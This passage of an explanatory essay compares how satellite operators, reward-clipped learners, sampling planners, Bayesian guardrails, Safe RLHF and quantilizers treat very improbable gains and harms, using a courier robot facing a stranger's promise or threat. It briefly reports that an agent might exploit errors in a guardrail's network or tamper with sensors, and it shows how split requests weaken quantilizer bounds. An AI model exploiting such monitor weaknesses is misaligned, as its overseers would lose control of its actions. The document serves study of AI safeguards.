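### Collisions in orbit

Satellite operators use a probability threshold to decide when to move a spacecraft. When tracking data suggest that two objects will pass close to each other (a conjunction), the operator estimates the probability of a collision from the objects' predicted paths and the uncertainty in those predictions. In its handbook on avoiding collisions, NASA (2026) recommends moving the spacecraft if the probability is above 1 in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. A more cautious operator can choose a lower threshold, such as $10^{-5}$.

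A manoeuvre should do more than bring the probability just below the threshold. NASA recommends reducing it by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude:

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{1.5}}\approx3.2\times10^{-6}$$

Beyond about this point, further reductions do less and less to lower the satellite's lifetime risk. The new path also must not create another conjunction with a collision probability above $10^{-4}$.

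Because the target is well below the threshold, a satellite that starts at higher risk can end up safer than one that starts at lower risk. A satellite with a collision probability of $9\times10^{-5}$ stays where it is, while one with a probability of $1.1\times10^{-4}$ moves and ends up with a risk about 28 times lower than the first satellite's. This is reasonable if most of the burden of a manoeuvre comes from making one at all, because going a little further then adds little.

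The operator also has to decide when to act. Most conjunctions turn out to be harmless as better tracking data arrive, so waiting can avoid an unnecessary manoeuvre. But if the danger remains, a late manoeuvre has to be larger. NASA gives no fixed rule for this choice, which often depends on practical matters such as who will be on duty.

Poor data are usually a reason not to move a satellite. NASA, for example, may consider a calculation based on old tracking data an unsuitable basis for a manoeuvre, because moving the satellite could put it in the path of something else. Aircraft designers, by contrast, are advised to take precautions when probabilities are unreliable. This makes sense because they can often add a backup system without creating much new danger.

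Collisions can produce anything from a few fragments to thousands large enough to cripple another spacecraft, but operators long left severity out of the decision because they assumed that every collision was a catastrophe. NASA now suggests that an operator with too many conjunctions to handle could relax the probability threshold by one order of magnitude, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, for collisions likely to produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces.

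### Starlink's lower threshold

SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds $3\times10^{-7}$, about 330 times lower than the usual threshold of $10^{-4}$. The company also uses criteria based on how close the objects will come, but the probability threshold it reports is the same however much debris a collision would produce.

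According to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, there were more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in June 2026, and an automatic system starts their manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The satellites made 207,152 of these manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. The older generation averaged about 36 per satellite per year and the newer one about 46.

In an earlier six-month period, SpaceX reported only 2,219 manoeuvres. According to Space Intel Report, the threshold for manoeuvring was then a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision, and the company thought the number of manoeuvres reflected its strict standard more than the danger. The totals are a poor guide to how dangerous space has become, because both the threshold and the number of satellites have changed.

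A large fleet needs a low threshold because the risks that each satellite accepts add up. Suppose 10,000 satellites each let one conjunction a month pass with a probability just below the threshold. With a threshold of $10^{-4}$, the expected number of collisions in a year is

$$10{,}000\times12\times10^{-4}=12$$

With a threshold of $3\times10^{-7}$, it is 0.036. Both figures are too high as forecasts, because most real conjunctions have collision probabilities well below the threshold, but the ratio between them shows why an operator with thousands of satellites can't use the same threshold as an operator with one.

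Reacting to small risks also means giving way to others. SpaceX says that other satellites manoeuvred to avoid its own fewer than 20 times in the six months, excluding cases in which operators had agreed to share responsibility. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times to avoid a single satellite, Tiantie Keji, and 13,541 times to avoid the ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres.

Someone who knew that Starlink satellites manoeuvre at a collision probability of one in a million could, in principle, make them move by putting a spacecraft on a path that reaches that threshold. This resembles Pascal's mugging in that a small probability makes whoever takes it seriously give something up. But describing a worse disaster wouldn't get a larger response, because the decision to move depends only on the probability of collision, and each manoeuvre uses a limited amount of propellant and time.

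An operator following the conjunction rule would also ignore the stranger's threat, whatever the stranger says the collision would destroy, because a collision probability of $10^{-20}$ is far below even Starlink's threshold.

### Clipped rewards

The rules for aircraft and satellites never have to cover a vast gain, but a program that maximizes reward could come across one. DeepMind clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. It did this because some of the games award single points and others hundreds, which makes it hard to use the same learning settings for all of them, and not to guard against vast gains.

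If the courier's designer did the same, an ordinary delivery would earn 1 instead of 10, and the stranger's prize would also earn 1. The robot would refuse both the promise and the threat, as it would with the utility limits of ±1,000.

With clipped rewards, a parcel worth 1,000 would also earn the robot no more than one worth 10, and a crash would subtract no more than a single delivery adds. Suppose the robot could make one extra delivery by crossing the motorway, which adds 0.0096 to its crash probability. The delivery adds 1 to the expected reward and the additional risk subtracts 0.0096, so the robot crosses. A designer who clips rewards this tightly needs some other way to prevent crashes, such as a chance constraint.

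Later systems limit rewards differently. Common implementations of PPO, a widely used training method, divide rewards by a running measure of their spread and then clip the result, often at 5 or 10. Developers who train language models on mathematics or programming problems often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which caps the reward at 1 by design.

Rescaling rewards without clipping them doesn't protect a planner, because dividing every reward by 100 leaves the order of the options unchanged. Moss and colleagues rescale the estimated values in their tree search so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For the courier, delivering the parcel would then score 0 and accepting the promise would score 1, so the robot would still prefer to hand over the parcel.

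### Discounting over time

Clipping limits the reward at each step but not the total. The stranger could offer a reward of 1 at every step for $10^{30}$ steps. If the planner simply added up these rewards, a $10^{-20}$ chance of receiving them would again be worth $10^{10}$.

Discounting later rewards limits how much an improbable gain can add to the expected reward. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so a $10^{-20}$ chance of the best possible future adds at most $10^{-18}$. The same limit applies to losses if no reward is below −1.

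| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Most that a $10^{-20}$ chance can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | $10^{-18}$ |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | $10^{-16}$ |
| 0.999999 | 1 million | $10^{-14}$ |
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | No limit |

A fixed time horizon has a similar effect. If a planner looks only 1,000 steps ahead and can receive a reward of at most 1 per step, its total reward is at most 1,000 even without discounting.

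Discounting doesn't help much if individual rewards have no limit. Suppose the prize of $10^{30}$ arrives after $t$ steps. With its original, unclipped rewards, the courier refuses the promise only if

$$10^{-20}\times10^{30}\times0.99^t<10$$

which requires a delay of at least 2,062 steps. The stranger can offset a longer delay by promising more. Each extra zero on the prize makes up for about 229 more steps.

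A planner with clipped rewards and discounting has bounded utility, even if the designer chose both settings only to make training easier. If the designer later raised the reward limit to $10^{30}$ so that the planner could take account of very large stakes, an improbable promise of a huge reward would sway it again, because nothing in the planner would reject the promise for being improbable.

### Simulations that never reach the prize

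Many planners don't calculate expected reward exactly. They simulate a limited number of possible futures and average the results. In $n$ independent simulations, the chance of seeing an event of probability $p$ at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 10,000 simulations, the chance falls quickly once the event's probability is below about 1 in 10,000.

| Event | Probability | Chance of appearing in 10,000 simulations |
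|---|---|---|
| Crash when crossing the motorway | 0.01 | Almost 1 |
| Crash on an ordinary delivery | 0.0004 | 0.98 |
| Event as likely as NASA's threshold | $10^{-4}$ | 0.63 |
| One-in-a-million accident | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
| Explosion on a delivery route | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Stranger's prize or threatened loss | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-16}$ |

The prize would almost certainly never appear in the courier's simulations, so the courier would estimate the value of accepting as 0 and keep the parcel. It would also ignore the threat. In practice, this is close to outcome discounting with a blurred threshold near $1/n$.

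Unlike a real discounting rule, sampling sometimes fails completely. If the prize appeared in one simulation, the robot would estimate the value of accepting at $10^{30}/10^4=10^{26}$ and hand over the parcel. The estimate is correct on average only because an extremely rare overestimate offsets almost certain underestimates.

The protection also depends on computing power. A designer who increases the number of simulations from 10,000 to a billion moves the blurred threshold from about $10^{-4}$ to about $10^{-9}$ without deciding that risks between the two deserve more attention. Sampling gives no protection to a planner that lists the possible outcomes and multiplies each reward by its probability, as the courier does in its original calculation.

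ConstrainedZero combines the two methods. Moss and colleagues calculate the probability of immediate failure by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which an action would fail, so a failure can count even if no simulation reaches it. A neural network estimates the probability of later failures, but if none of its training runs includes a particular accident, the estimate isn't based on any direct evidence that the accident can happen.

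The choice of error to minimize when training the network to estimate rewards can matter too. Moss and colleagues allow either squared error or absolute error. Minimizing the expected squared error gives the average reward, while minimizing the expected absolute error gives the median. A network that learned the median perfectly would value the stranger's promise at 0, no matter how large the prize was or how many runs the designer simulated.

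The median is a crude filter because it also gives no weight to a 40 percent chance of a reward of 1,000 if the robot otherwise earns nothing. Still, an ordinary training choice can make a planner disregard improbable payoffs without anyone writing a rule for it.

### Importance sampling

Missing a rare disaster is a more serious problem for engineers than missing a rare prize. Importance sampling makes rare events appear more often in the simulations and reduces their weight to compensate. If an outcome $x$ has a true probability $p(x)$ and the planner simulates it with probability $q(x)$, the estimated value is

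$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,u(x_i)$$

where $u(x_i)$ is the utility of the outcome in simulation $i$. On average, the estimate is correct as long as the planner gives some chance of being simulated to every outcome that affects the expected value.

Suppose the delivery route has a $10^{-10}$ chance of an explosion, which counts as a loss of $10^{12}$. The delivery earns 10, so the route's true expected value is about $10-100=-90$. If the planner runs 10,000 ordinary simulations, almost certainly none will include an explosion, so it will estimate the route's value as 10.

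Now suppose the planner makes the explosion happen in half of its simulations. Each simulated explosion then has a weight of $10^{-10}/0.5=2\times10^{-10}$ and contributes −200, while each safe delivery has a weight of about 2 and contributes 20. The average is −90, with a typical error of about 1, so the planner can now identify the route as a bad choice.

Luo, Bai, Hsu and Lee applied this idea to robots that plan under uncertainty. They started from DESPOT, a planner that compares policies on a limited set of sampled scenarios. Their version, IS-DESPOT, samples rare but critical scenarios more often and corrects their weights. They found that it improved planning on suitable tasks, and developed a way to learn which scenarios to sample more often.

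Importance sampling can restore improbable gains just as easily. If the courier simulated the stranger's prize in half its runs, each simulated prize would have a weight of $2\times10^{-20}$. The planner would correctly estimate the value of accepting at about $10^{10}$ and hand over the parcel.

The theoretically most efficient sampling distribution makes this worse. To estimate an expected value with as little random error as possible, a planner should simulate each outcome in proportion to

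$$p(x)\,|u(x)|$$

Taking the absolute value makes gains and losses count alike. If the courier considers refusing the threat, the threatened loss contributes $10^{10}$ to this measure and the normal delivery only 10. Because the method favors outcomes with the greatest effect on expected value, all but about one in a billion of the simulations would involve the stranger carrying out his threat.

If a designer oversamples only accidents, rare harms count in full, while gains much rarer than $1/n$ usually disappear from the estimate. This gives roughly the same results as one-sided discounting, so the courier would probably refuse the promise but give in to the threat, provided that its simulator included the threatened loss without capping its size.

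### Whether any of these systems has a rule against improbable gains

None of these systems discards a gain because it is too improbable. Aircraft certification and the thresholds for satellites leave gains out of the safety decision, so no benefit can justify breaking the limit. But those limits don't govern the choice among options that are all safe enough, so a company could meet every FAA requirement and still spend all its money on a $10^{-20}$ chance of a fortune.

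Bounded costs or rewards protect ACAS X and the learning programs. A sampling planner may have some protection even with unbounded rewards, but only because it is unlikely to simulate an improbable gain.

The safety systems do not follow one-sided discounting either, which would count every improbable harm in full. Aircraft regulators and satellite operators accept harms whose probability is below a threshold, much like probability discounting, although the rule on single failures in aircraft is stricter. ACAS X counts small probabilities in full but assigns even the worst event a fixed penalty.

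| System | Treatment of improbable harm | Treatment of improbable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Accepts catastrophic failures below about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, but no single failure may be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions | Leaves it out of the safety decision |
| ACAS X | Multiplies its probability by a fixed cost | Has no vast gains to consider |
| Spacecraft under NASA's guidance | Accepts collision probabilities up to $10^{-4}$, or about $10^{-3}$ for some low-debris collisions | Leaves it out of the decision to manoeuvre |
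| Starlink satellites | Accept collision probabilities up to $3\times10^{-7}$, subject to extra distance criteria | Leave it out of the decision to manoeuvre |
| Learning programs with clipped rewards and discounting | Count it, but limit its size | Count it, but limit its size |
| Planners that use ordinary sampling | Usually miss it if its probability is far below $1/n$ | Usually miss it if its probability is far below $1/n$ |
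| Planners that oversample accidents | Count it at close to its full expected weight | Usually miss it if its probability is far below $1/n$ |

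## Proposals to limit harm from AI agents by probability

Aircraft regulators can list the ways a flight may end badly and compare their estimates with decades of records. The designer of a general AI agent, which takes on whatever task its user describes, has no such list and few records, and so may not know even the rough probability of harm. Some proposals call for estimating that probability cautiously while the agent runs, and others for testing a language model against a limit before release. Quantilizers avoid the estimate by keeping the agent close to what people already do.

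### A guardrail that uses the most worrying plausible theory

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's proposed action and can block it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that works without knowing which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may be outvoted. If any member can veto an action, the member with the least plausible theory may decide the outcome. Their guardrail gives a veto only to members whose theories are plausible enough.

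A theory here gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data $D$ arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps theory $i$ if

$$P(i\mid D)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{j\le i}P(j\mid D)$$

The sum covers theory $i$ and every theory ranked above it. The designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps, and the guardrail blocks the action if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

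Suppose the courier wants to use an unfamiliar road, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.001.

| Theory about the road | Probability given the data | Sum down to this theory | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound surface | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0004 |
| Loose gravel | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.0009 |
| Black ice | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With $\alpha=0.05$, the guardrail drops the black ice theory, because 0.02 is less than $0.05\times1.00$. The estimate is then 0.0009, so the robot may go. With $\alpha=0.01$, the guardrail keeps the theory. The estimate rises to 0.02, and the robot has to find another road. A plain average over the three theories gives about 0.0008, which would also let the robot go.

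Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. The chance that this posterior ever drops below $\delta$ times the prior is therefore at most $\delta$. Otherwise, the posterior stays above $\alpha$, and the guardrail keeps the true theory because the sum in the condition can't exceed 1.

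This requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one, which must have a prior above zero. If that prior is one in a million and the designer wants 99 percent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-8}$.

A simpler version applies when the data are independent draws from one fixed source. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data the true theory is the most probable, so any theory with a larger product must predict more harm than the true one does. On the unfamiliar road this version picks black ice, since $0.02\times0.02$ is more than $0.90\times0.0004$. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent whose choices determine what it sees rarely has independent data.

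Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever pays a random reward that depends on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits, which the agent infers as it plays. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward is dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

The main version blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near 0, which prevented most explosions but earned little, and it rarely blocked anything when $\alpha$ was near 1, so explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. The test therefore gives little evidence that the cautious estimate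 beats an average at settings that let the agent do useful work.

The threshold also applies to single actions, so the risk over a whole game can be much higher, as with any cap per step.

### What the guardrail does about the stranger

As under a chance constraint, the courier may accept the safe promise but may not cross the motorway, however large the prize. Tossing a coin doesn't help it this time, because the guardrail checks the crossing itself after the coin has landed.

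For the threat, the result depends on where the $10^{-20}$ comes from. If every plausible theory gives the threatened harm that probability, refusing adds $10^{-20}$ to the estimate, and the guardrail permits refusing. But the stranger's story is more naturally treated as a separate theory, in which he has the powers he claims and refusing is certain to cause harm. With $\alpha=10^{-8}$, the guardrail drops this theory because its probability is too low. This effectively discounts small probabilities, though the cutoff applies to theories instead of outcomes.

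Once the threat's probability passes $10^{-8}$, the estimated harm from refusing jumps to 1, and the guardrail forbids the robot to refuse. The chance-constrained planner kept refusing until the threat's probability reached 0.0006, which is 60,000 times higher. A second stranger could then threaten the same harm if the robot hands over the parcel, and the guardrail would block both choices.

A smaller $\alpha$ makes this worse. For the guarantee to apply if the stranger is telling the truth, $\alpha$ must be below $\delta$ times the prior of his story. If that prior is $10^{-20}$, 99 percent confidence requires an $\alpha$ below $10^{-22}$, and his threat would then affect the guardrail's decisions from the start. As with a chance constraint, the size of the threatened loss never matters.

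Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method. Calculating the probabilities of all the theories takes a great deal of computation, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in a neural network that approximates them. Data also can't distinguish the theory that harm occurred from the theory that a sensor recorded harm, as long as the sensor works. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories, so it could still block an action that tampers with the sensor.

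### Improbable premises

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes this kind of guardrail in a larger proposal. Its "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing its own goals. To check another system's action, it would collect the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The paper recommends a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. It cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours as a precedent, but says nobody can yet quantify AI risks so precisely.

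The Scientist AI would also refuse questions whose premises are too improbable. The probability of harm given a premise is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the premise. If that probability is zero, the ratio is undefined, and if it is tiny, small numerical errors can produce almost any answer, and a capable agent might exploit those errors.

The stranger might ask what will happen if he has magic powers and the robot refuses. A cutoff on the probability of premises would reject this question. If the robot asks only how likely refusing is to cause harm, the premise is just that it refuses, which is ordinary, and the answer is about $10^{-20}$. The cutoff helps prevent arithmetic errors in the estimate, but it doesn't remove improbable gains from the agent's reward.

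*Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint by Razdan, proposes that an agent ignore anything less probable than a breakdown of its own reasoning or sensors, perhaps $10^{-10}$, because apparent evidence for it would more likely come from the breakdown. The courier would then refuse both the promise and the threat. This argument works only if the evidence would be about as likely to appear in a breakdown as it would if the improbable hypothesis were true. Like Rethink Priorities' argument, it also gives little reason to ignore improbable prizes whose odds are known exactly. Razdan leaves grave but very improbable accidents to separate safety analyses with their own thresholds.

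### Language models trained under a cost limit

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training moves the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second learned score for harmfulness, called the cost. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the problem is

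$$\max\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le0$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the reward and $C$ is the cost. This is an expected-cost constraint, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 99 answers each cost −1 and the hundredth costs 99, the average is 0 and the model meets the limit.

Training can also overshoot the limit without anyone noticing, because the developer estimates the average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on data that the training didn't use. From $m$ test answers with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, they compute an upper bound on the true average:

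$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

The multiplier $t$ depends on $\delta$, the accepted probability of error. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta=0.1$, the added margin is about 0.10. If the limit is 0, a model with a measured average of −0.05 fails and one with −0.2 passes. If a model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one. Training uses a stricter limit than the test to make failure less likely.

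Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a model over the limit with probability at most $\delta$. They assume that the test answers are independent, that their average follows a bell curve and that users' prompts resemble those in the test. $\delta$ limits the chance that the whole procedure goes wrong, not the share of harmful answers, which could be high in a model that passes.

The main check of the guarantee was 30 runs of the procedure on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, each using 1,000 training examples and $\delta=0.1$. Every resulting model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes in 30 runs would have about a 4 percent chance, so the result supports the guarantee, though only just. On a larger model, the new method met all five limits tested and Safe RLHF exceeded the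 two strictest, but each method was run only once per limit.

All of this relies on the learned cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming keywords than to an answer's meaning. It reports that its own cost model, trained on answers labelled harmful or harmless, agrees with human judgments about 92 percent of the time. A model that disagrees with people on about 8 answers in 100 is far too inaccurate to certify a harm rate of one in a thousand.

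If a language model trained this way controlled the courier, the size of the stranger's prize or threat would not directly affect its scores, because the reward and cost models rate the text of an answer and don't multiply the stranger's numbers by their probabilities. Whether the model handed over the parcel would depend on which answers people preferred in training and how it generalized from them. The cost limit would determine the choice only if the cost model rated one of the replies as harmful.

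Suppose the designer replaced the learned scores with real rewards and losses. The promise would satisfy the cost limit and raise the reward, so the robot would accept it. Refusing the threat would have an expected cost of $10^{10}$, so the limit would require the robot to give in. The test would almost certainly miss this, as a planner that uses ordinary sampling would. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need the bell curve but does need costs within a fixed range $R$. Its margin is

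$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With a range of $10^{30}$, 4,000 answers and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is about $1.7\times10^{28}$, and practically no model would pass.

### Language models and the St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. With some randomness in the answers, 26 gave finite bids, and the median bid was 10 dollars. These bids look like the caution people show, or a rule that ignores improbable prizes.

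The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, giving it an expected value of 21 dollars. This time, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected value instead of cautiously. Many therefore offered more for the shortened game than for the full one, although the full game pays at least as much however the coin lands. The 21 dollars include prizes with probabilities of about one in a million, so the models were not discarding those. Huang and colleagues asked for hypothetical bids, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and nobody in the study was trying to cheat the models. Still, the low bids in the original game are poor evidence that a model would turn down a mugger who states his prize and its probability.

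### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as those human couriers take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to $q$, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

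Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution. Keeping only a share $q$ multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most $1/q$, so the quantilizer's own probability $Q(a)$ satisfies

$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Multiplying both sides by any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, and adding up over all the actions, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

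MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent, which causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. *when to use quantilization* argues that people may leave out some failures when they write down a reward, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make. If everything missing from the reward is a harm, and the trusted distribution causes little of it on average, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result.

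To apply this to the promise, let the cost be 1 if the robot hands over the parcel and 0 otherwise. Suppose human couriers would accept such an offer one time in a million. With $q=0.01$, the robot accepts with probability at most

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01}=10^{-4}$$

A larger prize can move the action to the top of the ranking, but no further. The robot accepts one offer in 10,000 whether the prize is $10^{30}$ or $10^{300}$, even though its utility is unbounded. The robot is no more likely to accept the risky promise if human couriers are equally unwilling to cross the motorway for it.

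A designer can get a similar limit by drawing 100 actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best. By Boole's inequality, the chance that the 100 include handing over the parcel is at most $100\times10^{-6}$.

The threat works the same way, with the same limit, if people ignore it as reliably as the promise. But people often give in to threats. If one courier in a hundred would hand over the parcel, handing it over fills the whole top 1 percent and the robot always gives in. A mugger therefore does best with a threat that frightens people, and how frightening it is may depend little on the size of the loss he describes.

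For ordinary accidents, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the human couriers crash with probability 0.0004.

| Share $q$ | Highest probability of accepting the promise | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the couriers) | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.4 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1 |

The crash probability could reach its maximum if the couriers crash only on their fastest runs, which the robot's reward may favour. To guarantee that the robot stays within the risk budget of 0.001, the designer would need a $q$ of at least 0.4, which would make the robot only slightly more selective than the people it copies. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

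The designer also needs to know the trusted distribution well. To show with 95 percent confidence that couriers accept fewer than one such offer in a million, the company would need about three million recorded offers, all refused. If a learned model of the couriers mistakenly estimates the rate at one in a thousand, the robot will accept one offer in ten.

Taylor also pointed out that repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose the stranger splits his request, asking the robot to stop, then to open its hatch, then to let go of the parcel. A human courier would take each step with probability 0.01, given the ones before, so the chance of all three is one in a million. If each step leads towards the prize, it ranks first, and a robot that quantilizes every step separately with $q=0.01$ is certain to take all three. If the robot instead quantilizes once, over whole sequences of actions,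 the probability of all three is again at most $10^{-4}$.
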